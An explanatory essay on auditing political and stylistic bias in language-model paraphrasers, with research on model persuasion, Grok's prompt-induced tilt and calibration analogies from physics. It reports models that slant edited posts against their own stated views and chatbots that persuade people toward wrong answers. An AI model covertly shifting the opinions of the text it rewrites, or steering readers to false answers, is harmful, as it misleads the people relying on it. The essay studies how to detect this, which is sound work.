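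The researchers also asked each model to write its own statement about each topic. Across models and topics, the correlation between the opinion in the statement and the shift during editing was 0.41, so the stated opinions account for only about 17% of the variation in the shifts. Even that correlation may be partly due to the same classifier scoring both. The models' statements about atheism were favorable, but their edits tended to shift posts against it. A paraphraser's stated opinion is therefore a poor predictor of how it will change a text.

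### The neutral point

Tsirtsis and colleagues describe the effect of editing with a simple equation:

f(x) = mx + (1 − m)v

Here x is the opinion in the original, f(x) is the opinion in the edited version, and m is a number between 0 and 1. The editing model leaves the opinion v unchanged (f(v) = v) and moves every other opinion toward it. The opinion v is called the neutral point, but it need not be moderate or fair.

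Suppose m is 0.8 and v is 0.7, so that each text moves a fifth of the way toward mild support:

| Original opinion | Edited opinion |
|---|---|
| 0.2 (against) | 0.30 |
| 0.5 (undecided) | 0.54 |
| 0.7 (mildly in favor) | 0.70 |
| 0.9 (strongly in favor) | 0.86 |

The average shift is (1 − m) times the difference between v and the average original opinion. If the originals average 0.5, the shift is 0.04. If they average 0.7, it is zero, even though most of the texts' scores may have changed. A tester who reports only the average could therefore make this paraphraser appear to leave opinions unchanged by choosing a different set of texts. Plotting the edited scores against the original ones avoids this problem, because the slope of the line estimates m and the point where f(x) = x estimates v.

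That second estimate is unreliable when m is close to 1. A line with a slope of 0.98 and an intercept of 0.014 gives a v of 0.7, but lowering the intercept to 0.004 gives a v of 0.2. However, v matters less in that case because the paraphraser barely moves anything.

A good paraphraser would have an m of 1, leaving every opinion unchanged. A politically balanced paraphraser could still fail this test, because with a v of 0.5 and an m of 0.8 it would favor neither side but would weaken every argument it reworded. The equation cannot describe a model that makes mild supporters sound enthusiastic and mild opponents sound hostile. In their simulations, Tsirtsis and colleagues instead used curves fitted to the edited posts.

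Those simulations examined what might happen if people kept reading one another's edited posts. In the simplest version of the theory, everyone gives the same weight λ to their original opinion, and influence is evenly balanced across the network. The final shift in average opinion is then the initial shift multiplied by

(1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m))

With λ at 0.3 and m at 0.8, this factor is about 1.6, so an initial shift of 0.04 grows to about 0.06. In simulations of abortion posts on a real Twitter network, the final shift was up to 8.9 times the initial one. These are predictions, not observed changes in opinion. If they are right, readers' views could move toward v, which would complicate any audit that uses those readers as a standard.

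### Choosing a baseline

Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, argue that political neutrality has no clear definition, so neither does "political bias", which means a departure from neutrality. They instead compared the positions of 43 models with those of American legislators, judges and voters. Many models looked moderate overall only because strongly liberal positions on some topics offset strongly conservative positions on others. A model's average position is therefore a poor guide to how it might treat an argument about a particular topic. The political center in the United States may also be far from the center elsewhere.

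Even without an agreed baseline, turning a climate skeptic's post into a call for climate action is wrong, because it contradicts the source text. The baseline matters in closer cases, such as the choice between "on time on 70% of days" and "late on 30%". The paraphraser could give both figures, as Sher and McKenzie did when they told participants that 200 people would be saved and 400 would die. But one figure has to come first, and some readers may give it more weight.

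A community can settle such questions by procedure. Ashkinaze and colleagues cite research that describes Wikipedia's neutrality as more a process than an end result. Over three years, for example, editors rewrote the 39 facts in the article on clean coal technology 142 times. A model given the policy in a prompt lacks the argument between editors. A tester could recreate some of that argument by having people with different views revise a paraphrase until nobody objects. The result would still depend on who took part, and Vlahos and colleagues mention research that traces some of Wikipedia's bias to a lack of diversity among its editors.

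Another possible standard is that both sides accept the wording. "Pro-life" and "pro-choice" are the names the two sides prefer for themselves, but each fails because opponents object to what it implies. "Opponents of legal abortion" and "supporters of legal abortion" might do better. The tester has to count each side separately. If 76 of 80 drivers and 4 of 20 cyclists accept a description of a new bike lane, it has 80% approval overall but only 20% among cyclists. The 70% figure from Ashkinaze and colleagues does not show whether people with opposing views agreed. People can also accept vague wording because it leaves out the disputed point, so a tester would still need to check the meaning.

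A tester can avoid defining neutral wording by checking whether a model treats opposed texts alike. Tsirtsis and colleagues did this with a feature on X, formerly Twitter, that uses Grok to explain posts. They gave Grok 39 posts in favor of abortion rights and 39 against, and GPT-5.4 classified the 1,170 claims in its explanations. They then calculated

P(claim is pro-life | post is pro-life) − P(claim is pro-choice | post is pro-choice)

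Grok supported the pro-life posts more often. The result was 0.24, with a 95% interval from 0.09 to 0.38, where zero would mean that Grok supported both kinds of post equally often. One guideline in X's prompt encouraged Grok to challenge "mainstream narratives" if necessary. When the researchers removed that guideline, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

The same comparison would work for a paraphraser. If m is 0.8 and v is 0.7, an argument at 0.2 moves 0.10 toward the other side, while an argument at 0.8 moves only 0.02, and this difference shows the tilt. If v were 0.5, both arguments would move 0.06, and the paraphraser would pass even though it had weakened both. A tester therefore also needs to compare each paraphrase with its source text.

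Whether a model should treat opposing views equally depends on its task. A model that explains posts about climate change should not support denial as often as it supports the scientific evidence. A paraphraser only rewords posts, so it should reword one that denies climate change as faithfully as one that is accurate.

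## Is it circular to audit model-influenced human judgment with model-written paraphrases?

Suppose a town asks its residents whether school should start an hour later. Many have read a chatbot's case for the change, and 80% approve. The council wants to know whether the reasons or the chatbot's wording persuaded them. The question has no answer that everyone accepts, so the council can't check the residents' verdicts against one. It has a language model reword the case five times and shows each version to a new group of residents. Approval is 80% every time, so the council concludes that the reasons persuaded people and the wording made no difference.

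### The argument that the audit is circular

The council has used model-written prose to check the influence of model-written prose. The objection to this has five steps:

1. The audit is meant to find out whether people approved of an argument because of its content or because of some feature of model-written prose, such as polish or confidence.
2. The audit credits the content if approval stays the same across rewordings.
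3. A model writes the rewordings, so they all have the features of model-written prose.
4. A feature that is the same in every version can't cause a difference between versions.
5. Approval would therefore stay the same even if one of those features had produced it.

If all five steps hold, the council's stable 80% is no evidence that the content persuaded anyone.

The argument depends on step 3, a claim about how models write, because the other steps describe the audit or follow logically. Step 3 is only partly true. Models tend to impose a house style, but they can also write bluntly or hesitantly when told to, and a test that includes such versions varies some of the features in question.

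Circularity is therefore a matter of degree. Suppose that a feature of style really did produce the approval, and let v be the probability that the paraphrases vary it enough for approval to change. Assume also that approval always stays the same if the content was responsible. By Bayes' rule, a stable result then multiplies the odds in favor of the content by

1 / (1 − v)

A council that initially thinks the two explanations are equally likely should still give the content explanation a 50% chance if v is 0. It should raise that to 67% if v is 0.5 and to 91% if v is 0.9. In practice the council doesn't know v, and models can lower it at several points.

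### How models can narrow the test

A paraphraser that prefers assured, orderly sentences leaves rambling versions untested, even if every paraphrase is faithful.

A model may also decide which paraphrases are good enough to use. If it treats clumsy wording as a fault, it will reject the versions that could have exposed the effect of polished wording on people's judgments. A more accurate model does not always help. A confident claim and a hedged one differ in meaning, so a model that checks certainty correctly will reject every hedged paraphrase of a confident argument. This prevents false alarms, but the remaining paraphrases don't vary in confidence, so the audit can't test whether confidence affects people's judgments.

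Using different models to write and to judge may not help, because models from separate companies are trained on overlapping text and can share tendencies. One example is the cycles of wording that persisted when four models took turns.

Readers may have learned from models what neutral prose sounds like. Someone who reads chatbot answers every day might come to hear that style as ordinary and a hesitant human style as weak or biased. If so, people asked to check the paraphrases would be applying the models' standard. This is the most speculative part of the objection. Online workers preferred GPT-4's neutral rewrites to those of Wikipedia's editors, but that does not show where they got the preference. Comparing people who seldom use chatbots with people who use them daily would be a first step toward testing whether it comes from exposure to models.

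### A test can't detect what never varies

All of these routes lead to the same limit. A paraphrase test detects only the effects of features that vary among its versions. To see why, suppose that approval of version i is the sum

C + K + Uᵢ

where C is the contribution of the content, K is the contribution of the style that all the versions share, and Uᵢ is the contribution of whatever is peculiar to version i. The difference between two versions is

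(C + K + U₁) − (C + K + U₂) = U₁ − U₂

K cancels, so the test gives the same result whether the shared style adds nothing or 30 points. C cancels too, so the test never measures the content's contribution, and the tester credits the content only by elimination. The double rewrite relies on the same cancellation to remove a style that the tester regards as a nuisance, but here the council wants to investigate that style.

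The limit applies to human paraphrasers as well, because a person who faithfully rewords a confident argument will produce another confident argument. Models make the problem worse if their paraphrases are more alike than those written by people.

### The same readers, cleared and then blamed

Take two versions of the argument about the school day:

- Confident: "Starting school an hour later will definitely help pupils. Results rose at the nearby school that tried it."
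- Hedged: "Starting school an hour later might help pupils. Results rose at the nearby school that tried it."

Suppose that 80% of readers approve of the confident version and 50% approve of the hedged one, and that the paraphraser makes everything it rewords sound confident. The table shows what happens when the tester audits each version.

| Source text | Approval of source text | Approval of paraphrases | Tester's conclusion | What happened |
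|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident, written by a model | 80% | 80% | The content persuaded readers. | Confidence added 30 points, but every version had it. |
| Hedged, written by a person | 50% | 80% | Readers are inconsistent. | The paraphraser strengthened the claim, and readers responded. |

Readers respond to confidence the same way in both audits, but the audit of the confident text produces a false clearance and the audit of the hedged text produces a false alarm. A council that ran both would conclude that chatbots persuade through content and people through wording, even though the two arguments offer the same evidence.

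Readers in the second audit may still be at fault. If they can see that all the evidence comes from one school, a 30-point rise is hard to justify, even though "will definitely" could reasonably suggest that the writer knows more than "might" does. The weakness would then be real, but the audit's description of it would be wrong, because the readers reacted to a stronger claim, not a rewording of the same one.

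Real paraphrasers are less uniform and sometimes soften firm claims. If a paraphraser softened a fifth of its versions of the confident argument to the hedged level, average approval of the paraphrases would be six points lower than for the source text, at 74%. An audit would need about 770 readers of the source text and 770 of the paraphrases to have an 80% chance of detecting that drop. But a good equivalence check should first remove every paraphrase that changed the certainty, and the drop would then disappear. A tester who suspects that confidence affects approval therefore has to vary it on purpose, in a separate comparison.

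### Do models argue with more conviction than people?

The example assumes that model-written arguments sound more confident than human ones and that confidence persuades. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence on both points. In the main experiment, 888 of the 1,242 participants took a quiz of ten two-option questions and could earn money for correct answers. Some took the quiz alone. The rest chatted about each question with a persuader, either another participant or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, who argued for the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. The human persuaders could earn money by succeeding.

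Quiz takers chose the answer the persuader argued for 67.5% of the time when the persuader was Claude and 59.9% of the time when it was a person. The gap was larger when the persuader argued for the wrong answer (45.7% with Claude and 35.4% with a person). People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% of the questions right, compared with 55.1% on questions where Claude argued for the wrong answer.

Liu and colleagues then counted how often the chats used hedges, boosters such as "deeply", and maximizers such as "completely", which put something at the extreme of a scale. Claude used more maximizers than people did, but fewer hedges and boosters. In an analysis that also included message length and emotional tone, only maximizers helped explain Claude's advantage, accounting for about 1.4 of its 8 points. Hedging did not predict whether quiz takers complied.

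Claude hedged less than people, but the study provides no evidence that this made it more persuasive. Even the result for maximizers is tentative, because the analysis was exploratory and ignored how the words were used in context, and maximizers may accompany some other persuasive feature. A second model, DeepSeek v3, used them more often than Claude but was not significantly more persuasive than people overall. Nothing in the study suggests that confidence has an effect as large as the 30 points in the example.

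The result for maximizers reversed with newer models. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 with human persuaders on British policy questions. The humans included 56 elite competitive debaters, but the models moved people's agreement by 4.6 points more on a 100-point scale. The models used fewer maximizers, boosters and hedges than the humans, and adjusting for all three did not reduce the models' advantage.

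The number of checkable claims did predict persuasion. The models made about 37 per conversation. A model limited to messages of human length, sent at human speed, made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching.

A faithful paraphraser would keep all 37 claims, because claims are content. If approval stayed the same, the council could rightly conclude that the exact wording did not matter, but not that residents had weighed good reasons. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that people may take the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case.

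*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found almost no average difference in persuasiveness between models and people (0.02 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.09), though results varied widely between studies.

The evidence that models hedge little is more consistent. They hedged little in both persuasion experiments, and *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026), a paper on how models communicate risk, cites earlier research that found the same. Confidence is therefore plausibly a feature that model-written versions share. But maximizers went from more common than in human arguments to less common, so a tester can't rely on a fixed list of such features.

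### Can readers correct for a model's influence themselves?

Residents might learn from experience which arguments to discount, but Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) found in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* that this depends on whether anyone tells people the right answer. In one of their experiments, students discussed reasoning questions with a chatbot. For the first four questions, the chatbot argued either always for the right answer or always for the wrong one. For the fifth, which was the question the student had answered correctly with the most confidence, it always argued for the wrong answer.

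Among students who saw the correct answer after each conversation, the chatbot persuaded 67% of those it had previously helped and 21% of those it had previously misled. Among students who didn't see the answer, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Over the first four questions, the chatbot persuaded the students without feedback much more often when it was right (81%) than when it was wrong (48%). They responded to something in the arguments, but they did not use it to decide how far to trust the chatbot later. Liu and colleagues found that quiz takers adjusted more if they had stayed sure of a correct answer while Claude argued against it. They complied less often afterward, so knowing the subject may partly replace feedback. Neither feedback nor knowledge helps much with the school day, because no one can announce the right answer and residents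 may know little about the evidence.

### The experimenters' regress

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998) describes a similar circularity in physics, which the sociologist Harry Collins called the experimenters' regress: a correct result is one that comes from a working instrument, but a working instrument is one that gives correct results. When nobody knows the correct result in advance, there seems to be no way to establish either one first.

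Collins's main example is the early search for gravitational waves. Joseph Weber reported detecting them, but six other experiments did not find them. Collins argued that no formal test could show which detectors were working, and that the dispute ended through negotiation among scientists, whose careers and interests affected the outcome.

The encyclopedia entry rejects this account. Weber's critics put pulses of known energy into their detectors and found them in the data, whereas Weber's analysis method missed such pulses. The critics also exchanged data and programs, and found no waves when they applied Weber's preferred method to their own data. The entry concludes that physicists had good reasons to believe the critics, though no formal rule required it.

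The council could copy the test with pulses by having a person write confident and hedged versions of a short argument and showing them to readers. If 80% approve of the confident version and 50% approve of the hedged one, the council knows that confident wording raises approval of that argument by 30 points. It then puts the confident version through the full audit. If the audit finds that wording makes no difference, it has missed a large effect, and the council would have little reason to trust its clearance of the chatbot's argument. This test checks whether the paraphraser hides a suspected influence, whereas the planted changes discussed earlier check whether the subject responds to content.

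Collins did not accept that a substitute signal could prove an instrument reliable, and his objection has some merit here. The council can plant only the features it has thought of, and the chatbot's argument may have succeeded because of a different one. But a planted signal can still show that an audit is unreliable.

### Calibrating thermometers without a standard

Thermometers are a more hopeful example, because scientists had to calibrate them before they had any reliable measure of temperature. *Inventing Temperature*, a set of NYU lecture notes on the philosopher Hasok Chang's book of that name, explains that a mercury thermometer measures temperature by how far the mercury expands, but checking that mercury expands evenly requires already knowing the true temperature. With the freezing and boiling points of water set at 0 and 100, an alcohol thermometer read 44 and a water thermometer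 read 26 when a mercury one read 50.

In 1772 Jean-André De Luc tried to determine which thermometer fluid was most accurate by mixing hot and cold water in known proportions and calculating the temperature of the mixture. Mercury thermometers came closest to the calculated values. But his calculations assumed that water needs the same amount of heat for every degree, which other scientists disputed. A check that a paraphrase preserves the original meaning can similarly rely on a judge whose accuracy is unproven.

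Henri Victor Regnault, who published his results in 1847, avoided most of these assumptions. He required only that thermometers of the same type agree with each other. Mercury thermometers failed this test because their readings depended on the kind of glass. When an air thermometer read 350 degrees, mercury thermometers made from two kinds of glass read 354 and 360.5. Air thermometers filled to different densities agreed to within about 0.3 degrees. Regnault therefore chose air for high temperatures, although he had not proved that air expands evenly.

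Regnault's method worked because he varied the things that might have caused errors. Five paraphrases from one model are like five mercury thermometers made from the same glass, whose agreement can't show whether the glass is distorting the readings. A tester following Regnault would use a model from another company, change the style of the paraphrases, or have a person write them, and then check whether the audit result stays the same.

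A flawed instrument can also help reveal its own flaws. The NYU notes on a later chapter give Chang's example of scratched glasses, which still let the wearer see the scratches. Similarly, Belem and colleagues used a model judge to detect paraphrasers' changes in certainty, then reduced those changes with a better instruction. Chang calls this kind of repeated improvement epistemic iteration. It does not always lead to the right answer, because any fault in the paraphraser that the judge can't detect will remain after each round of corrections.

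Regnault did not reach a final proof either. Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* explains that someone could always think of another condition to vary, so scientists had to judge when the agreement was good enough. A paraphrase test is open-ended in the same way, because its result covers only the features that the tester has varied.

### Why paraphrases are harder to calibrate

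Regnault assumed that an object has only one temperature at a time, so two thermometers that disagree can't both be right. But an argument's approval level may depend on its wording. In the example, 80% is correct for the confident version and 50% for the hedged one. Every version has some style, so none gives the "real" figure. If two paraphrasers lead to different results, both may be working properly but producing different kinds of wording.

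The NYU notes also mention a case that Regnault's test could not have resolved, in which several types of thermometer are each self-consistent but give different readings from one another. Paraphrase tests could easily produce this result. Suppose approval is 80% for every model-written version and 60% for every human-written one. The council would know that authorship affects approval, but not which figure to use.

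Agreement between thermometers or microscopes is more convincing when they work in different ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Ian Hacking's example of small dots that appear in cells under several kinds of microscope. Light waves, electrons and sound waves are very unlikely to all create the same false pattern. Two language models trained on similar text are much more likely to share a bias.

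Readers may also learn from models. If their views drift toward a model's neutral point, as the simulations of edited posts predict, their verdicts on model-written paraphrases could become more stable as the model's influence grew. A tester could look for this drift by giving new readers the same set of old human-written arguments each year. A change in verdicts would not necessarily show a model's influence, because opinions also change for other reasons.

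The circularity therefore does not invalidate the audit in principle. A tester can reduce it by varying a suspected feature with a method that does not share the paraphraser's bias. How much the available methods help depends on which features they leave unchanged.

### A second model family

The easiest change is to use a paraphraser from another company. Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025) did this in *Only a Little to the Left*, which measured the political bias of 11 models. They took 89 political statements from two questionnaires and had GPT-4 write a reworded version and a politically opposite version of each. One of the researchers checked all 178 versions and found two failures, which GPT-4 then corrected. GPT-4 was also one of the models tested, so the team repeated the analysis with versions written by Llama 3.1 405B.

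Faulborn and colleagues call the difference in results "negligible". That is fair for GPT-4, whose bias score on the reworded statements differed by only 0.005 on a scale from −1 (left) to 1 (right). There was little sign that GPT-4's measured bias depended on having written the statements itself. But for two versions of Falcon 7B, the difference was 0.15. That is substantial, because even the most biased models in the study were only about halfway to the left end of the scale. Some of it may be chance, since the comparison has no margins of error.

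Even perfect agreement would not have ruled out a shared bias. In the same study, three families of open models scored near zero before instruction tuning (training to follow requests) and further left afterward. Those scores describe the models' answers rather than their paraphrases, but if the same training also affects how models reword political statements, replacing one instruction-tuned paraphraser with another could preserve the slant.

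A GPT-4 paraphrase can change a statement's style even when a person has approved it. One original statement praised a strong leader who "does not have to bother with parliament and elections", which GPT-4 reworded as a leader who "isn't encumbered by the constraints of elections and parliamentary procedures". The position is much the same, but the casual tone is gone, and another model might well have removed it too.

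Changing the paraphrasing model is most informative when the results disagree. If approval is 80% with one paraphraser and 65% with another, the paraphrases differ in a way that affects readers, and the tester can look for the cause. If approval is 80% with both, the agreement supports the result only to the extent that the two models write differently.

### Human-written paraphrases

Having people write the paraphrases removes the model's choice of words, as long as the writers don't use a chatbot. Liu and colleagues told participants they would be excluded if they used generative AI. A tester who recruits writers online needs a similar rule and some way to enforce it. Even writers who follow the rule may have picked up habits from the model-written text they read.

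Writers will also copy the text they are given. Someone asked to preserve the meaning of "will definitely help" should keep the confidence, so the test still can't detect the effect of that confidence. The council could instead give writers a bare list of the claims and evidence and ask them to make the case without seeing the chatbot's version. Some would probably write more forcefully than others, so confidence would vary. But the result would then depend on whoever wrote the list, who has to choose between saying a later start "will" help and saying it "might" help.

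### Rewording by opponents

People who oppose the proposal have a stronger incentive to find the wording that matters. The council could ask them to write the least appealing version they can, and let supporters object to anything that changes a claim. An opponent might write, "One nearby school tried this and its results rose. Maybe ours would too." If supporters complain that "maybe" weakens their case, the two sides have to discuss whether the confidence was part of the argument or only its presentation. Similarly, researchers with rival theories sometimes design experiments together so that neither side can dismiss the method afterward.

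Approval that survives the opponents' best attempt to lower it is better evidence than stability across friendly paraphrases. A fall in approval is harder to interpret, because opponents look for the worst case and an ordinary rewording might have little effect. Supporters could also reject so many changes that only minor ones remain. Neither side will vary a feature that both take for granted, so if everyone involved has come to regard polished, model-like prose as normal, every version may be polished.

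### Claim-by-claim checks

The council can also have people check the claims one at a time, without the original prose. They would check whether results rose at the nearby school and whether the later start was the likely cause. If residents doubt both claims when they read them separately but approve of the full argument, its presentation may have persuaded them. They may also have had their own reasons for wanting a later start, so the council would need to ask them.

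The people who verify the claims need time and reliable sources. In the conversations that Hackenburg and colleagues studied, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with whether people felt that their partner had "lied or made things up". If the checkers use a chatbot to look up answers, or a model lists the claims, the audit again depends on a model. Some of the disagreement is also about priorities, and checking every claim about exam results would not settle how residents should weigh an extra hour of sleep against a later end to the school day.
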